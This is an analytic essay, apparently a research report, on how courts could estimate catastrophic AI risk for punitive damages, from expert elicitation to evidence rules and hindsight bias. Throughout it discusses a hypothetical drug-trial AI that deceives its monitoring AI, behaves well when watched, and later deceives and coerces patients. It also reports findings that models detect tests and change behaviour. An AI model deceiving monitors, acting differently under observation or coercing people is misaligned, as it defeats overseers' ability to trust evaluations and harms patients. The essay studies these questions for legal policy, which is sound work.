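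Estimating whether a system *would* do something is also difficult because the system may detect that it is being tested. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, the model labeled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from every traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. Detecting a test can change what a model does. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that, across a panel of 20 models, telling a model it was taking an alignment test reduced the weight it gave to strategic benefits when judging a war.

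Some results are more reassuring. The simulated conversations at OpenAI raised far less suspicion than traditional tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the model's developer, reports that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as in real use, except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The drug-trial system deceived the AI monitoring it, so it might have behaved well in May because it knew someone was watching. The expert could therefore reasonably say that 2 percent is too low, but she could not tell from the test results by how much.

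### Other ways to reach a figure

An expert who distrusts the pathway method could start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable cases. Base rates have a good record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from a 2022 tournament whose answers are now known. Individual forecasters, including domain experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasting), did no better than simple formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

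Comparable cases are hard to choose. No AI system has caused an uninsurable catastrophe, but until recently few could have. An expert could compare the drug-trial system with nuclear reactors, new medicines or ordinary software, and the estimate would depend largely on that choice. Jackson and colleagues add that engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system works in settings that nobody has fully described.

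Structured elicitation draws on many experts instead of one. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's answers and could then revise their own. This reduces the influence of status and removes disagreements that come only from misreading the question. The researchers caution that these probabilities summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The average probability for catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5 percent, with a confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4 percent. That interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and a lawyer could misuse it by presenting it as the range of individual experts' estimates, which can be far wider.

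In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes surveying experts regularly and paying them for honest answers. His mechanism rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than the respondents predicted. If respondents expect most others to answer honestly, they earn the most by answering honestly too. Trout would use the results to set fees that developers would pay the government, but a jury could also use the survey results because they would be on record before the harm occurred.

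Forecasting tournaments appeal mainly because they score participants' accuracy. The scores from the 2022 tournament don't show whom to believe about catastrophe, since accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk. Participants also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and domain experts an 8.6 percent chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did.

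A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose the drug-trial company had argued in May that its system could not escape, that it would not try, and that the company's monitor would stop any attempt. The patients' expert has already put numbers on the first two claims. If a reasonable person would have expected the monitor to stop nine attempts in ten, her N would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Safety cases are useful because they are specific to one system and written before the outcome. But the people who write them usually want to deploy the system, and a safety case may not include any probabilities.

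Insurers' prices can also be used to estimate the risk, and insurers have a reason not to underestimate it because they would lose money. If an insurer charged $20 million a year for $10 billion of cover, the implied chance of a loss that used up the whole policy would be at most 0.2 percent a year. It would probably be lower, because premiums also cover the insurer's costs. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that insurers also charge extra for uncertainty. Insurers have no useful loss data for such rare events, so he expects them to model what could cause them and inspect developers, as nuclear insurers do with power plants.

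*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes AI catastrophe as a risk whose probability will remain very uncertain to insurers for some time. A more basic problem is that N covers only harm that nobody can insure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes a limit on the largest possible loss among the standard conditions for insurability. A premium for the first $10 billion of harm gives only indirect evidence about the next trillion.

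### How far experts disagree

A tenfold difference either way is small compared with the disagreement about AI catastrophe in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a Harvard audience with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* covers 22 forecasters and experts, chosen because they disagreed. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* draws on a larger panel, which answered questions in May and June 2026.

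| Source | Respondents | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 1,321 AI researchers | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same question | Mean 50.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Concerned group; skeptical group | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20%; 0.12% |
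| Forecasting Research Institute | Median expert, if AI progress is slow; if rapid | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08%; 1% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities, by 2030 | 21.5% |

Some of the spread comes from differences in the questions, since losing $100 billion is a far smaller disaster than losing a tenth of humanity. But the concerned and skeptical groups answered the same question, and their estimates differ by a factor of about 170. The 2023 survey has a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, and a lawyer could quote either. Individual estimates run from almost zero to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

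None of these figures is about a single system. Weil told Filan that jurors do not need the overall probability that AI causes human extinction, only the risk that the developer should have seen in its own system. A survey can still help check an estimate of that risk. Suppose companies make a thousand deployments like the drug-trial one by 2030. If each carried an independent 0.2 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 86 percent. The company's expert would point out that this is far above what the panel predicted, and the patients' expert would have to explain why this system was much more dangerous than most.

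The company should be careful with this argument. Spreading the median expert's 1 percent over a thousand deployments gives each a risk of about one in 100,000. If the harm were $1 trillion, N would be only $10 million. But the panel was estimating the chance that at least 800 million people would die, a harm of $8 quadrillion at $10 million a life. N would then be $80 billion, 40 times what the patients' expert proposed.

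### Whether a judge would admit the estimate

Jurors hear these figures only if a judge allows the expert to testify. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs that decision in federal courts, which hear many tort suits between citizens of different states. RumbergerKirk's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702* traces the standard to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping out unreliable science. The Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method goes wrong, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it.

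Since December 1, 2023, Rule 702 has explicitly required the side calling an expert to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The text in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* requires the testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule's drafters were correcting judges who had been too lenient, and Bloomberg Law's *Expert Evidence Rule Will Be Tool to Improve Scientific Testimony* quotes their complaint that some courts had "failed to apply correctly the reliability requirement".

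The patients' expert could easily show that her testimony would help, and her capability tests are ordinary data. The 2 percent estimate is harder to defend because nobody has checked the pathway method against actual AI catastrophes, so it has no known error rate for them. Jackson and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modeling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record in predicting artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work), which makes their forecasts hard to calibrate. The company's lawyers would certainly cite *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), in which the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so.

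She can fairly reply that the judge has to find her method reliable but does not have to agree that the risk was 0.2 percent. Engineers use the same kind of decomposition for reactors, and OpenAI has measured how far some forecasts of model behavior miss. The *Daubert* factors are also flexible, so no single one is decisive. Her case would be stronger if she gave a range and explained what each end assumes. The drafters' note, as quoted in Team Evidence's *2023 Amendment*, warns forensic experts against claiming absolute certainty, and by stating only "2 percent" she would imply more precision than she has.

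A judge would probably let her describe the tests, the pathways and perhaps a range for the system's capabilities, but could well exclude the 2 percent figure. The patients could still argue that the company was careless, but without a figure for N they would have no basis for punitive damages of the kind Weil proposes. The same rule applies to a company expert who wants to testify that the risk was practically zero, but only the patients need an expert, because they have to prove N. State courts have their own rules. New York's courts, for example, ask whether the field generally accepts a new scientific method, so the lack of consensus would be even harder to overcome there.

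### Whether a reasonable range exists

Weil wants jurors to choose from a range of reasonable estimates. A skeptic can object that no such range exists when the probabilities are tiny and nobody can test them. Accident records show that one in two is an absurd estimate of an ordinary driver's chance of crashing on the way to work. For an AI catastrophe, no comparable record can show that an estimate of one in a million is reasonable and one in a thousand is not.

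*AI and the Future of National Security* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) recounts that in 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to proceed. The atmosphere did not ignite, but that was likely whether the true odds were one in a million or one in a thousand. Compton had physicists who could calculate how such a reaction would behave, but AI developers have no comparable theory, which is why Trout expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely. He was writing about how closely a compensable harm is correlated with uninsurable risk, but the objection applies to N as well.

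The skeptic goes too far in concluding that every estimate is as good as any other, because evidence can rule out the extremes. A company whose system deceived its testers in May could not reasonably have put the risk at zero in June. An expert who gave every routine deployment a 2 percent risk would have to explain why the world had survived so many of them. Such checks also catch experts who ignored a test result or made an arithmetic mistake. The remaining estimates may still span a hundredfold range, as in the drug-trial case.

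A reasonable person who can't choose within that range might average the estimates, since N is an expected value. With equal weights, the average of 0.02, 0.2 and 2 percent is 0.74 percent, which makes N $7.4 billion. The highest estimate accounts for most of that average. If the judge excludes that expert, the average falls to 0.11 percent and N to $1.1 billion, so a single ruling on who may testify could change the award by more than $6 billion.

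Weil replies that anyone trying to reduce AI risk faces the same difficulty as a jury. Any program to reduce the risk, whether it uses regulation, subsidies or philanthropy, rests at least implicitly on an estimate of how large the risk is, because without one nobody could say whether the program was worth its cost. Regulators also have to make their estimate earlier than a jury does, before a system's failure has provided evidence about it, though how much of that evidence a jury may use is a separate question. Weil told Filan that regulators also have to know what to do about the risk, as well as how large it is.

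The reply is right that regulators need an estimate, but they often don't need a precise one. Suppose a $50 million test would halve the risk from the drug-trial system. Even at the lowest estimate, the test would avert $100 million of expected harm, so a regulator can require it without deciding between $200 million and $20 billion, whereas a jury setting punitive damages has to pick a figure. Weil's point is stronger when the regulator must decide whether to forbid a deployment. If the system would bring society $5 billion in benefits, forbidding it makes sense at $20 billion of expected harm but not at $200 million, so the regulator needs the same estimate as the jury.

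## What a later incident may and may not prove

The experts in the drug-trial case worked from what the company knew, or should have known, on June 1. The jurors also know that the system later deceived and coerced patients. Anyone deciding today how dangerous the system was would treat this as strong evidence, but the jurors have to decide how dangerous it looked on June 1, and only some uses of the incident help with that.

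### How far the incident moves the estimate

The patients' expert gave a 2 percent chance that the system was dangerously misaligned, meaning here that it would take its catastrophic pathway if it could. Suppose a dangerously misaligned system has a 50 percent chance of causing an incident like this one during a trial. Suppose also that any other system has a 1 percent chance, since it might still mistreat patients if its training had rewarded it too heavily for filling places.

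Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In its simplest form,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here it is 50 percent divided by 1 percent, or 50. The odds of dangerous misalignment were 2 to 98 before the incident. Multiplying them by 50 gives 100 to 98, a probability of about 51 percent. Counting gives the same answer. Among 10,000 such systems, 200 would be dangerously misaligned, and 100 of those would cause such an incident, as would 98 of the other 9,800. So 100 of the 198 systems that caused an incident would be dangerously misaligned.

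If the chance that the system is capable stays at 10 percent, the risk of catastrophe rises from 0.2 percent to about 5 percent. With a catastrophe valued at $1 trillion, the expected cost rises from $2 billion to about $50 billion. This result depends heavily on a guess that 1 percent of systems that were not dangerously misaligned would have treated patients this way. If 10 percent would have, the incident would raise the chance of dangerous misalignment from 2 percent to only about 9 percent.

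The same update would bring the experts somewhat closer together. The lowest risk estimate used a 1 percent chance that the system would act if capable, and the highest used 5 percent. After the incident, these chances would rise to 34 and 72 percent, reducing the difference from fivefold to about twofold. The experts would still disagree about capability, so the highest estimate of the overall risk would be about 43 times the lowest, down from 100 times.

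All this is correct as reasoning about the system. An engineer deciding in November whether to switch on another copy should start from 5 percent. But the company could not have made this calculation on June 1, because the incident had not happened yet.

Updating can also hurt plaintiffs. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil points out that an incident makes a catastrophe from that particular system less likely, because the company will probably withdraw it. The jurors also know that the company switched the system off on October 20 and that no catastrophe had happened. If they counted everything they know, they would put the chance that the June deployment ended in catastrophe at zero, and N would be zero after every near miss. To get 5 percent, they have to count the incident but ignore the shutdown and the absence of a catastrophe.

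### Weil's two statements

Weil makes two claims about this that are hard to reconcile. In the forum post just mentioned, he says that knowing about the incident could help evaluators choose which pathways to analyze, but that their probability estimates "should not update" on it, because nobody had that knowledge when the company made its decision. In his *Lawfare* essay, he answers doubts that anyone can estimate N by saying that jurors will be in "an improved epistemic position" by the time they set the award, because a specific system will have failed and how it failed will be new evidence of how risky it was to deploy.

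The two statements are consistent if the forum post is about the risk a reasonable person would have seen on June 1 and the essay is about the risk as we understand it now. Jurors certainly know more about the risk as we understand it now, but the award depends on the risk as it would have been seen on June 1. On this reading, jurors have better information that they are not allowed to use.

On a more charitable reading, the incident helps jurors find out what a reasonable developer would have seen. A regulator in May had to consider everything the system might do, while a jury knows which behavior to look for in the files and which tests to ask about. This advantage is real but smaller than the essay's argument requires, because it helps jurors search the record but does little to settle what probability the record supported. The three experts had already read the whole file, and their estimates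 of N still ranged from $200 million to $20 billion.

Weil could instead give up the rule in the forum post and let juries use the updated figure. The company would then pay for a $50 billion risk when a reasonable person would have seen a $2 billion risk. That would resemble the rule in *Beshada*, which treated manufacturers as if they had known what nobody could have known. It would also change what developers expect to pay, and therefore how the award deters them. The forum post is the better guide to what Weil means by N because, unlike the essay, it defines the term.

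### Searching the record with the incident in mind

Weil expressly allows using the incident to choose pathways, but this can inflate N. N is a sum over pathways, so each added pathway raises it even if nobody changes a probability. Suppose the incident leads the patients' expert to think that the system might have corrupted the trial's data and put a lethal drug on the market worldwide. If she assigns this a 1 in 10,000 chance and $5 trillion of harm, N rises by $500 million. The addition is fair if a competent evaluator would have listed the pathway in May, but not if it occurred to her only because she knew how the trial had gone wrong. She should be able to point to something from before June 1, such as a published list of hazards, that would have led a careful person to it.

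The incident can also show which test to ask about. Suppose evaluators were already using a standard test for deception in May, and a reasonable developer would have run it, but the company did not. The company has kept a copy of the system, so an expert runs the test now, and the system fails.

The result is new, but the test already existed, and the company would very probably have got the same result in May. If a dangerously misaligned system fails the test 90 percent of the time and any other system fails it 5 percent of the time, a failure raises the probability of dangerous misalignment from 2 percent to about 27 percent. The risk becomes 2.7 percent and N about $27 billion. This increase is legitimate because a reasonable developer would have had the result on June 1. The expert knew where to look because of the incident, but the calculation does not use the incident as evidence.

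The test has to have existed in May in the form the expert used. The company's lawyers should ask how many versions she tried, and whether she ran it on systems that never caused trouble.

### The incident as evidence of carelessness

Jurors often cannot see how careful a developer was, because logs may be incomplete and employees have reasons to recall being careful. Suppose that half of all developers are careless, that 5 percent of careless developers cause harm, and that 1 percent of careful ones do. Among 1,000 developers, 25 careless ones and 5 careful ones would cause harm. Harm therefore raises the probability that a developer was careless from 50 percent to 25 in 30, or about 83 percent. Jurors who reason this way are using the harm to infer whether the developer was careful when it made its decision, not faulting it for failing to know what was learned later.

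Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, argues that an outcome is relevant whenever it was more likely to happen under one side's account of the facts than under the other's. Its weight depends on what other evidence the jurors have. If discovery has produced a full record of the company's tests and meetings, the injuries add little, much as an eyewitness adds little to a video of the same collision.

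The 83 percent also depends on the figures used to calculate it. Judge Richard Posner and others have suggested that jurors should ideally start from even odds, to favor neither side. Wittlin would let them start from the actual rate of carelessness and then consider the harm as evidence. If only one developer in ten is careless, then out of 1,000 developers, 5 careless ones and 9 careful ones cause harm, and the probability that a developer that caused harm was careless is 36 percent. Plaintiffs have to show that carelessness was more likely than not, so on those figures the harm alone would not be enough.

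How well precautions work matters just as much. If one developer in ten is still careless, but care cuts the chance of harm from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, then a developer whose system caused harm was careless with 85 percent probability. If care cut the chance only to 4 percent, the figure would be 12 percent. Weil writes that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. To the extent that he is right, careful developers will have incidents almost as often as careless ones, so an incident will be poor evidence of carelessness. An incident is much stronger evidence when a simple check could have caught the failure, as with the open internet connections in the test incidents of 2026.

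A finding of carelessness does not by itself raise N, because a company can be careless about a small risk. N changes only if the jurors also conclude that the company had, or should have had, specific information that would have raised a reasonable person's estimate.

### Whether hindsight is a mistake

Psychologists usually treat it as an error when people give a higher estimate of a risk after the event has happened. *The skewing effect of outcome evidence* (Pelled, 2023) describes a dispute between behavioral economists, who share that view, and rational-choice theorists, who reply that people are often updating correctly on new evidence.

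In Wittlin's first example, a toaster explodes, which is a good reason to think that it was more likely to explode than most. If the manufacturer knew how dangerous the toaster was and the jurors do not, the explosion helps the jurors work out what the manufacturer knew. Her counterexample is a father who bets half of his children's money on black at roulette. Everyone knows that he had a 52.6 percent chance of losing, so whether he won has no bearing on whether the bet was prudent. On her account, an outcome can be evidence about the facts, but once the facts are known, it cannot help anyone judge how much risk is acceptable.

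Wittlin requires two steps before an outcome can show that a defendant's estimate of the risk was unreasonable. The outcome must be evidence that the estimate was wrong, and the error must be evidence that the estimate was unreasonable. The second step fails in a case like *Roe*, where every competent anesthetist would have made the same mistake. It is also weak for predictions about AI systems, because careful evaluators can get them wrong by a factor of 20.

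In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), the philosopher Brian Hedden considers a juror who learns that a train derailed on a dangerous stretch of track. He argues that she should now think the railroad's evidence pointed more strongly toward a derailment than she would have thought without knowing the outcome. One of his two reasons is that she never has all of that evidence, because a long-time employee has seen things that no courtroom summary can convey. Evidence points toward the truth more often than away from it, so the derailment is some reason to think that the evidence she is missing pointed to danger.

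The standard reply is that this argument holds only for hidden facts. Jurors may infer from an outcome that there was a bad test result nobody recorded, or a warning somebody deleted. They may not use the outcome to raise the probability that the facts they already have supported. If they have the company's whole file, and it supported an estimate of 0.2 percent on June 1, it still supports that estimate after the incident.

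Hedden's second reason is an objection to the word "never". People are often unsure what a body of evidence supports, even when they have all of it. He imagines someone analyzing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who cannot remember which of two versions of a formula is correct. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9 percent chance of getting the cancer, and the other gives 0.1 percent. If she then learns that an exposed person got the cancer, she should be fairly sure that the first version was right. The outcome gives her a better idea of how to read the data she already had.

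He supports this with a point about probability. Most philosophers accept that if you learn that your evidence strongly supports a claim, you should become more confident in the claim. Whenever A makes B more probable, B also makes A more probable. So if you learn that the claim is true, you should become more confident that your evidence strongly supported it.

Jurors listening to the three experts are in much the same position as the person with the formulas, because the experts read the same file and came to different numbers. Suppose the jurors trust all three equally at first. On the figures used above, the incident had about a 1.5 percent chance if the lowest estimate of misalignment was the right reading of the file, 2 percent if the middle one was, and 3.5 percent if the highest was. Once the jurors learn that it happened, their trust should shift from a third each to 21.5, 28.6 and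 49.9 percent. This shift raises the weighted average of the experts' original values for N from $7.4 billion to $10.6 billion.

Hedden's second argument can therefore justify raising the estimate even without any hidden facts, though by far less than the jump from $2 billion to $50 billion. Whether jurors may use that argument to set N depends on what they learned from the incident. If competent evaluators in May knew how to read such a file, and the experts at trial disagree because one of them reads it badly, the jurors can use the incident to help tell which one. If nobody in May could have known which reading was right, the jurors have learned something that the reasonable person of June 1 did not know, and they should not change N. The standard reply is therefore nearly right as a rule about N, though it is too strong as a rule about rational belief.

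None of this means that real jurors shift their estimates by the right amount. Hedden says that people can shift too far, though he also worries that efforts to stop jurors from using hindsight may make their judgments less accurate. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants and concluded that harmful outcomes systematically distorted people's estimates of probability. Pelled grants for the sake of argument that fact-finders update rationally, but still thinks they should disregard outcomes in most cases because of how considering them affects incentives.

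Hindsight can also affect what witnesses remember expecting. The forum post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* argues that people who are unsure what they used to think, and who trust their own judgment, should conclude after an event that they had expected it more than they would otherwise have guessed. As a commenter objected, what someone believed on an earlier date is fixed, but their estimate of it can still change. An engineer at the drug-trial company who barely thought about recruitment in May might later testify honestly that she had expected trouble with it, so what she wrote in May is better evidence of what she expected then.

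### When the accident is enough

Courts already accept some accidents as proof of carelessness. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may find a defendant negligent without evidence of a particular careless act. The second Restatement of Torts includes, among other things, a test of whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. The third uses a test of whether accidents of this type ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position were negligent. Courts have applied the doctrine to surgeons who left sponges inside patients and to drivers who ran off an empty road.

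How much a later incident proves depends on the type of accident, not its severity. Wittlin observes that a sponge left inside a patient can be better evidence of malpractice than a fatal heart attack after surgery. Careful surgical teams almost never leave a sponge behind, but some of their patients do have heart attacks.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a similar doctrine for AI. A plaintiff who proved that a model had malfunctioned could take the question of breach to the jury without further evidence, and the jury could find for her. He offers two definitions of malfunction, which courts could combine. One covers behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. The other covers behavior that violates a clear expectation of safety held by users or third parties. The drug-trial system would meet the first definition, since a human recruiter who lied to patients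 and coerced them into taking a dangerous drug would have committed serious wrongs. Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove it was not negligent.

His main argument is that if a model misbehaves this badly, the developer probably either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew about the danger and released the model anyway. As a practical reason, he adds that plaintiffs may struggle to find experts willing to testify against developers, because many people who know enough used to work for those companies, still own shares in them or rely on them for access to their models.

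The practical reason is strong, but the inference has the same weakness as the 83 percent. It works if careful developers seldom release models that behave like this, and nobody has the figures to show that. Until better figures exist, a court might reasonably adopt the weaker version, which lets the developer answer with evidence of what it did and doesn't shift the burden of proof.

The doctrine would also not help establish N. Ramakrishnan concedes that plaintiffs who can win without proving fault have less reason to investigate a developer's precautions and internal debates. Estimating N requires records of those precautions and debates, so a rule that made compensation easier to get could leave juries with less evidence when they set punitive damages.

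### Keeping later events from the jury

A judge decides how much the jurors hear about later events. Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Rule 403 lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, of confusing the issues or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Because the danger must outweigh the value substantially, and not just slightly, the rule favors admitting evidence.

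Judges disagree about how these rules apply to outcomes. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), which Wittlin discusses, a police officer had shot a driver who reached into his coat. A majority of the federal appeals court held that the jury should not have heard that the driver was unarmed, because it would then "possess more information than the officer possessed" when he fired. The dissenting judges thought this fact was relevant to how the driver had moved and whether the officer was telling the truth. They seem right on the second point. If an engineer testifies that the drug-trial system never deceived anyone in May, jurors can treat its conduct in July as a reason to doubt him without assuming that anyone knew in May what it would do.

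The court can hardly exclude evidence of the patients' injuries, because harm is one of the things they have to prove. But the company would have a good argument under Rule 403 for excluding the 5 percent figure. On Weil's definition, the figure is not an estimate of N, and a juror who hears an expert give it will find it hard to go back to 0.2 percent. Even without the figure, jurors who hear about the incident could make a rough version of the same update in their heads.

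Plaintiffs often want to tell the jury about other accidents. Courts generally allow this if those accidents were substantially similar to the one in the case, and how similar they must be depends on what the plaintiff wants to prove. In *Four Corners Helicopters v. Turbomeca* (1992), a federal appeals court explained that proving a condition was dangerous requires a high degree of similarity, while proving that the defendant had notice of a danger requires less. The date of the other accident also matters. If another copy of the drug-trial system deceived patients at a different hospital in August, that could not have put the company on notice on June 1, but it could still help show that the system had the flaw all along.

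Under Rule 407, plaintiffs cannot prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning by showing that, after an injury, someone took a measure that would have made it less likely. The usual justification is that defendants would otherwise hesitate to fix things. The judge may admit the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. Many courts also read the rule as covering the measure but not the investigation that led to it, so the jury might see the company's internal report on the incident even if the judge excludes evidence of the new monitor it recommended.

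Rule 407 bars using a precaution to prove negligence only if the precaution came after the injury. Suppose the company deployed its system on June 1 and added a second monitor on August 15. If two patients sued over that deployment, one hurt in July could not use the new monitor to prove negligence, but Rule 407 would not stop one hurt in September from doing so. In the September patient's case, only a judge applying Rule 403 could keep the jury from treating the August precaution as something the company should have thought of in June.

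No court has had to decide how Rule 407 applies to N. The patients could argue that they are offering the new monitor to show the size of the risk, a purpose the rule does not mention. The company would answer that N matters only because it measures how culpable the deployment was. The company probably has the better argument, because a precaution adopted after the injuries mostly reflects what the company learned from them.

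## How much knowing the outcome changes people's judgments

Even if a judge excludes other evidence, the jurors in the drug-trial case will know that patients got hurt. Psychologists have measured the effect of such knowledge since 1975, when Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* described three experiments. He gave people accounts of historical, political and clinical cases and asked how probable various outcomes had been. People who were told that a particular outcome had happened rated it as more probable than people who weren't told how the case ended. He called this "creeping determinism".

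Knowing the outcome also changes experts' judgments. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters 1999) describes a 1988 study of doctors and medical students. Among those who did not know the correct diagnosis, 30 percent ranked it first of five possible diagnoses, compared with 50 percent of those who knew it and tried to answer as if they didn't.

### The drawbridge experiment

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested the effect in a negligence case. Each of 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour tape with slides about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Nobody used the bridge in winter, and the city had to decide whether to keep an operator there anyway to raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. An operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage. Under the Hand formula, the operator is worth paying for if the yearly chance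 of a flood is above 10 percent. The tapes included an instruction to use that threshold.

One group of 25 heard six witnesses at a city planning hearing, set before any flood. A second group of 26 heard the same witnesses at a trial, set after a barge had lodged under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision. A third group of 25 heard the same trial, but the judge also reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have turned out differently. The city's lawyer also asked this group to imagine that no flood had occurred.

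In the planning hearing, 24 percent of participants would have hired the operator. In the ordinary trial, 57.7 percent found the city liable for not hiring one. With the warning, 56.0 percent did, which was not a statistically significant difference. So most of the people who knew about the flood found the city negligent for a decision that about three quarters of the planning group would have made.

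The case was close, which helps explain why so many verdicts changed. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous sixty years, or about 8 percent, though never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in winter in ten years, while a retired one remembered four or five in forty. When the evidence is this close to the threshold, a small change in a juror's estimate can reverse the verdict. The mean estimate rose only from about 9 percent in foresight to about 13 percent in hindsight, as calculated from the averages Kamin and Rachlinski report for each verdict.

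The experiment has several weaknesses. With about 25 people in each group, the true gap between the hearing and the ordinary trial could plausibly be from 8 to 59 percentage points. The participants were students who decided alone, and nobody told them that the plaintiff had the burden of proof. Their estimates clustered on either side of the threshold, with 14 people choosing 5 percent and 11 choosing 15 percent. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that some participants may have picked a verdict first and then a number to fit it.

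The paper also notes that the planning group may have been the one that erred, because people may underestimate dangers that haven't yet materialized. That possibility would generally not help a negligent city much, but a city that acted reasonably could still object, because the legal standard is what looked reasonable before the flood.

### Therapists and a railroad

Later researchers used larger and more varied samples. In *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, LaBine and LaBine (1996) gave 297 community residents cases about therapists treating potentially dangerous patients. In one version the patient became violent, in another he did not, and the third didn't give the outcome. People who read about violence rated it more foreseeable, thought the therapist's actions less reasonable and were more likely to find negligence than either of the other groups. The comparison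 with the group given no outcome shows that learning of the violence made judgments harsher, and not only that learning of a good outcome made them milder.

The experiment closest to Weil's proposal concerned punitive damages. *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (Hastie, Schkade and Payne, 1999) showed people eligible for jury service a video about a railroad that regulators had ordered to stop running trains on a hazardous stretch of track. A third of them decided, before any accident, whether the railroad should have to comply with the order. The others learned that an accident had happened and decided whether the railroad was liable for punitive damages. Almost every measure differed sharply between the two groups. *What Juries Can't Do Well* (Hastie and Viscusi, 1998) gives figures from what appears to be the same experiment, with 277 mock jurors. In foresight, 33 percent decided against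 the railroad, compared with 67 percent in hindsight.

Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, replied that this design cannot establish any hindsight bias. The two groups did have different jobs, since one decided whether to lift a safety order and the other decided whether a company had been reckless. The instructions on recklessness also required that the danger had come about, which only the second group could find. Still, recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so it is surprising that twice as many people decided against the railroad on the more demanding question.

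Lempert also pointed out that Exxon paid for part of the research while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He vouched for Hastie's integrity and did not want readers to dismiss the work because of its funding. But he worried that a company can distort the overall picture by choosing which questions to fund, even if every study is sound.

Stallard and Worthington ran a similar experiment in 1998, mainly to test a remedy. Peters reports that without the remedy, knowing the outcome raised findings of negligence from 29 to 57 percent.

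| Experiment | Who decided | Against the defendant in foresight | Against the defendant in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamin and Rachlinski | Students | 24% | 57.7% |
| Stallard and Worthington | Mock jurors | 29% | 57% |
| Hastie and Viscusi | Mock jurors | 33% | 67% |
| Hastie and Viscusi | State judges | 15% | 25% |

Three quite different cases each produced a gap of roughly 30 percentage points among lay people. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) cites six legal studies, including most of these, for its conclusion that the bias routinely affects judgments of a defendant's past conduct. *Hindsight bias and law* (Giroux, Coburn and colleagues, 2016) systematically reviews the bias's effects in medical malpractice, forensic investigation, negligence, patent and criminal cases.

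Across psychology, the average effect is smaller. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more probable. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which would put a typical person who knows the outcome at about the 65th percentile of people who don't. By a standard conversion, the lay verdicts in the drawbridge and railroad cases shifted by about twice that average difference. Part of the reason may be that a verdict is a yes-or-no choice, so in a close case a modest change of opinion can change many verdicts.

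### Judges and expert witnesses

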